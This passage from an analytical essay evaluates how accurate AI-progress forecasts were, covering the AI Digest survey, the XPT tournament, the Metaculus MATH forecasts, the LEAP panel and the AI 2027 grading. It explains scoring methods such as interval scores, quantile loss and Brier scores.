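| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
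| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% of 111 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

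On six of the seven questions, the median was closer to the result than the starting value was. The exception was public concern, where the median missed by 1.4 percentage points and assuming no change would have missed by 0.2.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast came from combining two groups whose median forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. During the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The quantile loss of a median forecast is half its error, so the two groups' losses are about 15 and 5, compared with 0.35 for the combined median.

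Some of the other misses arose partly because respondents were given baselines that were too low. Binksmith and colleagues listed 35% as the best Cybench score because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for an earlier OpenAI model. The revenue baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the true total was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stated baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, which removes about half of the error, measured in doublings. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

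Even the most successful respondents missed the revenue figure. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third overall, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had predicted about $17 billion. She had also been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her rank shows only that most other respondents did worse.

### Coverage without widths

Across all seven questions, 702 of the 906 intervals (77.5%) contained the result. That is close to the 80% requested and far above the coverage in Yaniv and Foster's experiments with general-knowledge questions.

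But these 906 intervals were scored against only seven results. A single revenue figure decided all 111 revenue intervals. Averaging the coverage of the seven questions gives 76.7%, with a standard error of about 4 points even if we treat the questions as independent, so the true coverage could plausibly be 70% or 85%. Giving an interval was also optional, and only 35–39% of those who answered each question gave a valid one. They may have had more practice at forecasting than the rest.

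Coverage and distance from the median rank the questions differently. FrontierMath had by far the smallest miss of the four benchmarks measured in percentages, at 0.7 points. Yet its coverage was lower than for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, whose medians missed by 7.1 and 12.6 points. (Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3%, so the coverage there may refer to the older figure.)

An interval score could give a third order, but it needs the widths of the intervals, and Epoch AI published only the coverage.

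Another group of forecasters gave intervals that are too narrow whatever the outcomes. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) collected readers' 90% intervals for AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was about how an AI system would rank in a programming contest, and any possible answer falls outside at least half of the intervals. Calibrated readers would miss 10% of the time on average, so at least half of them could miss on no more than one question in five. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

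### Probabilities for OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest survey also included four yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its own models. The Brier score applies directly to the group's median probability on each question.

| Area of risk | Median probability | Raised? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
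| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average score over the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. But that comparison depends on a judgement about whether to count one of the questions. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks unresolved, because OpenAI had replaced the framework it referred to. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes". Without that question the average falls to 0.14, which is better than saying 50% each time.

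### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. The organisers also asked short-run questions, partly to learn whether people who forecast the near future accurately hold particular views about the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

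Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems then achieved:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
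| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Brier scores computed from these numbers would not show that the experts were the better forecasters. If the event is "at least as much progress as there turned out to be", it always happens, because the evaluator chose the threshold after seeing the result. Someone who had been certain of perfect benchmark scores and an immediate gold medal would receive no penalty.

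These probabilities work as a rough check on calibration. If each is the probability given to at least as much progress as occurred, it equals 1 minus the PIT, and a calibrated forecaster's values would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an average as low as the superforecasters', and about a 1 in 25 chance of one as low as the experts'. But the questions were hardly independent, because better language models helped with all of them. In the extreme case, where a single surprise caused all four results, the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. The record is evidence that the superforecasters were too pessimistic about AI progress, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the four results were linked.

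By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

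Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

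### Scores for the MATH forecasts

The MATH benchmark is one of the few cases where forecasters' quantiles are public. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives the middle 50% of its community's forecast for the best score by June 2023, and Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) does the same for the end of 2024. At 50% coverage, the interval score penalizes each point by which the result falls outside the interval as much as four points of width.

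| | By June 2023 | By the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 70.71–79.53% | 92.87–97.15% |
| Median | 76.3% | 95.05% |
| Result | 69.6% | 94.8% |
| Distance from median | 6.7 | 0.25 |
| Interval score | 8.82 + 4 × 1.11 = 13.3 | 4.3 |

The second forecast looks far better, but it appears to date from just before the question closed, when the answer was nearly known.

The three criteria can disagree. Compare the first forecast, from Metaculus, with a hypothetical rival forecast that has an interval of 60–80% and a median of 70%. Coverage and distance from the median both favour the rival, because its interval contains the result and its median misses by only 0.4 points. But Metaculus has the better (lower) interval score, 13.3 against 20, because the penalty for its narrow miss is smaller than the penalty for the rival's extra width.

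The result depended on the question's rules. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting* (2023) explains that the paper behind the 69.6% also contained a method that did about 10% better but used training data that the rules excluded. Counting that method would have raised the result to about 76–80%, near the median or the upper end of the Metaculus interval.

Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, had made his own forecasts in July 2022. For the best MATH score in 2024, he gave a median of 80.7% and a 95% quantile of 97.5%. The AI experts in the XPT gave 80% and 95%. We can't compute the interval score for a central interval without a lower quantile, but we can add the quantile losses for the median and the 95% quantile. The experts gave the result a 21.4% chance, which suggests that it fell between their median and their 95% quantile. The table assumes a result of 88%.

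| Forecaster | Loss at median | Loss at 95% quantile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 3.65 | 0.475 | 4.125 |
| XPT experts | 4.00 | 0.35 | 4.35 |

Steinhardt's total loss is lower by 0.225 for any result between 80.7% and 95%, so the ranking doesn't depend on the exact figure. His median was also closer to the result. Coverage is the same for both forecasts, because the result was below both upper quantiles. The experts had the lower loss at the upper quantile, because theirs was closer to the result. A difference this small on one question is no reason to prefer either forecaster on the next.

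The superforecasters' first answer shows how large the loss from a badly placed upper quantile can be. In the opening stage of the XPT, their 95% quantile for the same question was 55%. The result was 88%, so the loss at that quantile was 31.4, about 90 times the experts' loss. They had not allowed for Minerva, a language model that raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% in July 2022. Steinhardt thinks some of them may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

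In 2023, before the 2024 results existed, Steinhardt ranked the forecasters by comparing their forecasts with a newer one from Metaculus. The Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95% quantile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the experts' 95% quantiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. All four should have been near 5% if the older quantiles were right. This method would inherit any bias in the newer forecast, but the actual results later supported the same ranking, since the experts had given both results a higher probability than the superforecasters had.

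### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, known as LEAP, questions the same people every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP began in June 2025 and completed its first three waves of questions that year, covering general AI progress, AI in scientific discovery, and adoption. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters.

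Most of these superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a US-sponsored geopolitical forecasting tournament. Others did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. Their advantage in geopolitics lasted for several years, but the XPT results give little reason to expect the same advantage in forecasting AI benchmarks.

Few of LEAP's many forecasts have resolved so far. One question was when AI systems would beat a group of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes median answers of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Once the date is known, comparing it with these medians will show only which group's median was closest.

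For another set of LEAP questions, panelists read several scenarios of AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each one as the best match for reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's report at first presented these predicted shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. In the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), readers objected that nobody had asked the panelists for probabilities, and the institute then changed the wording.

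A predicted vote share differs from a probability of winning. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of a two-party vote, the candidate has about a 95% chance of winning when the forecast's standard deviation is 3 points, but a 69% chance when it is 10 points. Likewise, a panelist could be sure that 55% of colleagues would choose a scenario, and so be certain that it would come first. Putting 0.55 into the Brier formula for "this scenario comes first" would wrongly treat that predicted share as the panelist's probability. An evaluator can instead measure how far each predicted share was from the actual one after the panel votes.

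### Measuring pace instead of probability

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and lead to superintelligence. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast events have moved relative to that scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

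The group's overall estimate is about 0.65 for the quantities it could measure. In the scenario, for example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Averages over categories, such as compute or revenue, give between 0.58 and 0.66. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Seven of the 15 are about compute, and the group preferred the category averages so that compute would not dominate. That is a reasonable argument, but the group made the choice after the results were known.

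One of the multipliers is ambiguous because the graph published with the original forecast contained an error. Progress in METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario's dates, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in that graph.

A multiplier can't be used to tell whether the forecasters were calibrated, because the scenario is a single path with no probabilities attached. Someone who thought it 90% likely to be roughly right would get the same 0.65 as someone who thought it 10% likely, so the method doesn't penalize overconfidence. The method is meant to adjust the forecast. The group calculates that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of in 2027. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, it moves that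 range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### One year of progress, many questions

Most of the questions in these records depend on how quickly AI systems improved over the same few years. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one general level of capability. Binksmith and colleagues found that respondents who expected high values on one question usually expected them on others too. A one-year leaderboard is therefore closer to a single comparison between optimists and pessimists than its number of questions suggests. Even if the questions were independent, it may take several hundred of them to separate forecasters whose knowledge differs slightly.

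Forecasters also chose which questions to answer and when. For example, 380 people answered the RE-Bench question, but only 317 answered the revenue question. Anyone who skipped revenue and Cybench avoided two of the questions on which the group did worst. Those who answered after the o3 announcement knew more than earlier respondents. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before the announcement. His colleague Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved.

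Selection may also explain why some groups of forecasters overestimated AI progress and others underestimated it. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that the published predictions it checked for 2025 mostly overestimated progress, and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive results. The XPT organisers invited their participants and gave them all the same questions, and those participants underestimated progress.

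Some of the apparent error in a forecast can come from changes in the benchmark or in how it was measured. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks use live data from the web. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the original seven tasks. For FrontierMath, the 24% that respondents saw came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose highest figure for o3 was 18.7%.

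A low interval score is also weak evidence of skill when scores are near a benchmark's ceiling. On Metaculus, the middle 50% of the community's forecast for MATH at a later date runs from 94.7% to 98.8%, and that interval is narrow partly because no system can score above 100%. Forecasters don't always notice a ceiling. Some respondents predicted an average score on RE-Bench above the highest possible, which was about 1.82.

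Short-run forecasting records have so far done little to settle disagreements about the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later scored similarly on their benchmark forecasts. The second group did slightly better, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39). In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

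*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate calibration records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments would produce outcomes from several different years. According to the review, it is an open problem whether methods that work for short-run questions also work for distant ones.

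Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, are easier to score than most. For the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, she gives a median of $110 billion, a 20% quantile of $60 billion and an 80% quantile of $300 billion. The outer two quantiles form a central 60% interval, so the interval score is its width plus five times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The interval is 2.3 doublings wide, so revenue of $30 billion, one doubling below it, would score 7.3.

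She also lists five tasks that she expects AI systems to manage by then and five that she expects them to fail, with about 80% confidence in each prediction. If the ten were independent, someone whose predictions each had an 80% chance of being right would get at least eight right about two times in three, and someone with a 60% chance on each would do so one time in six. Ten predictions are few, but including both successes and failures makes the result less dependent on the overall pace of AI, because unexpectedly fast progress would make the first five more likely to come true and the other five less likely.
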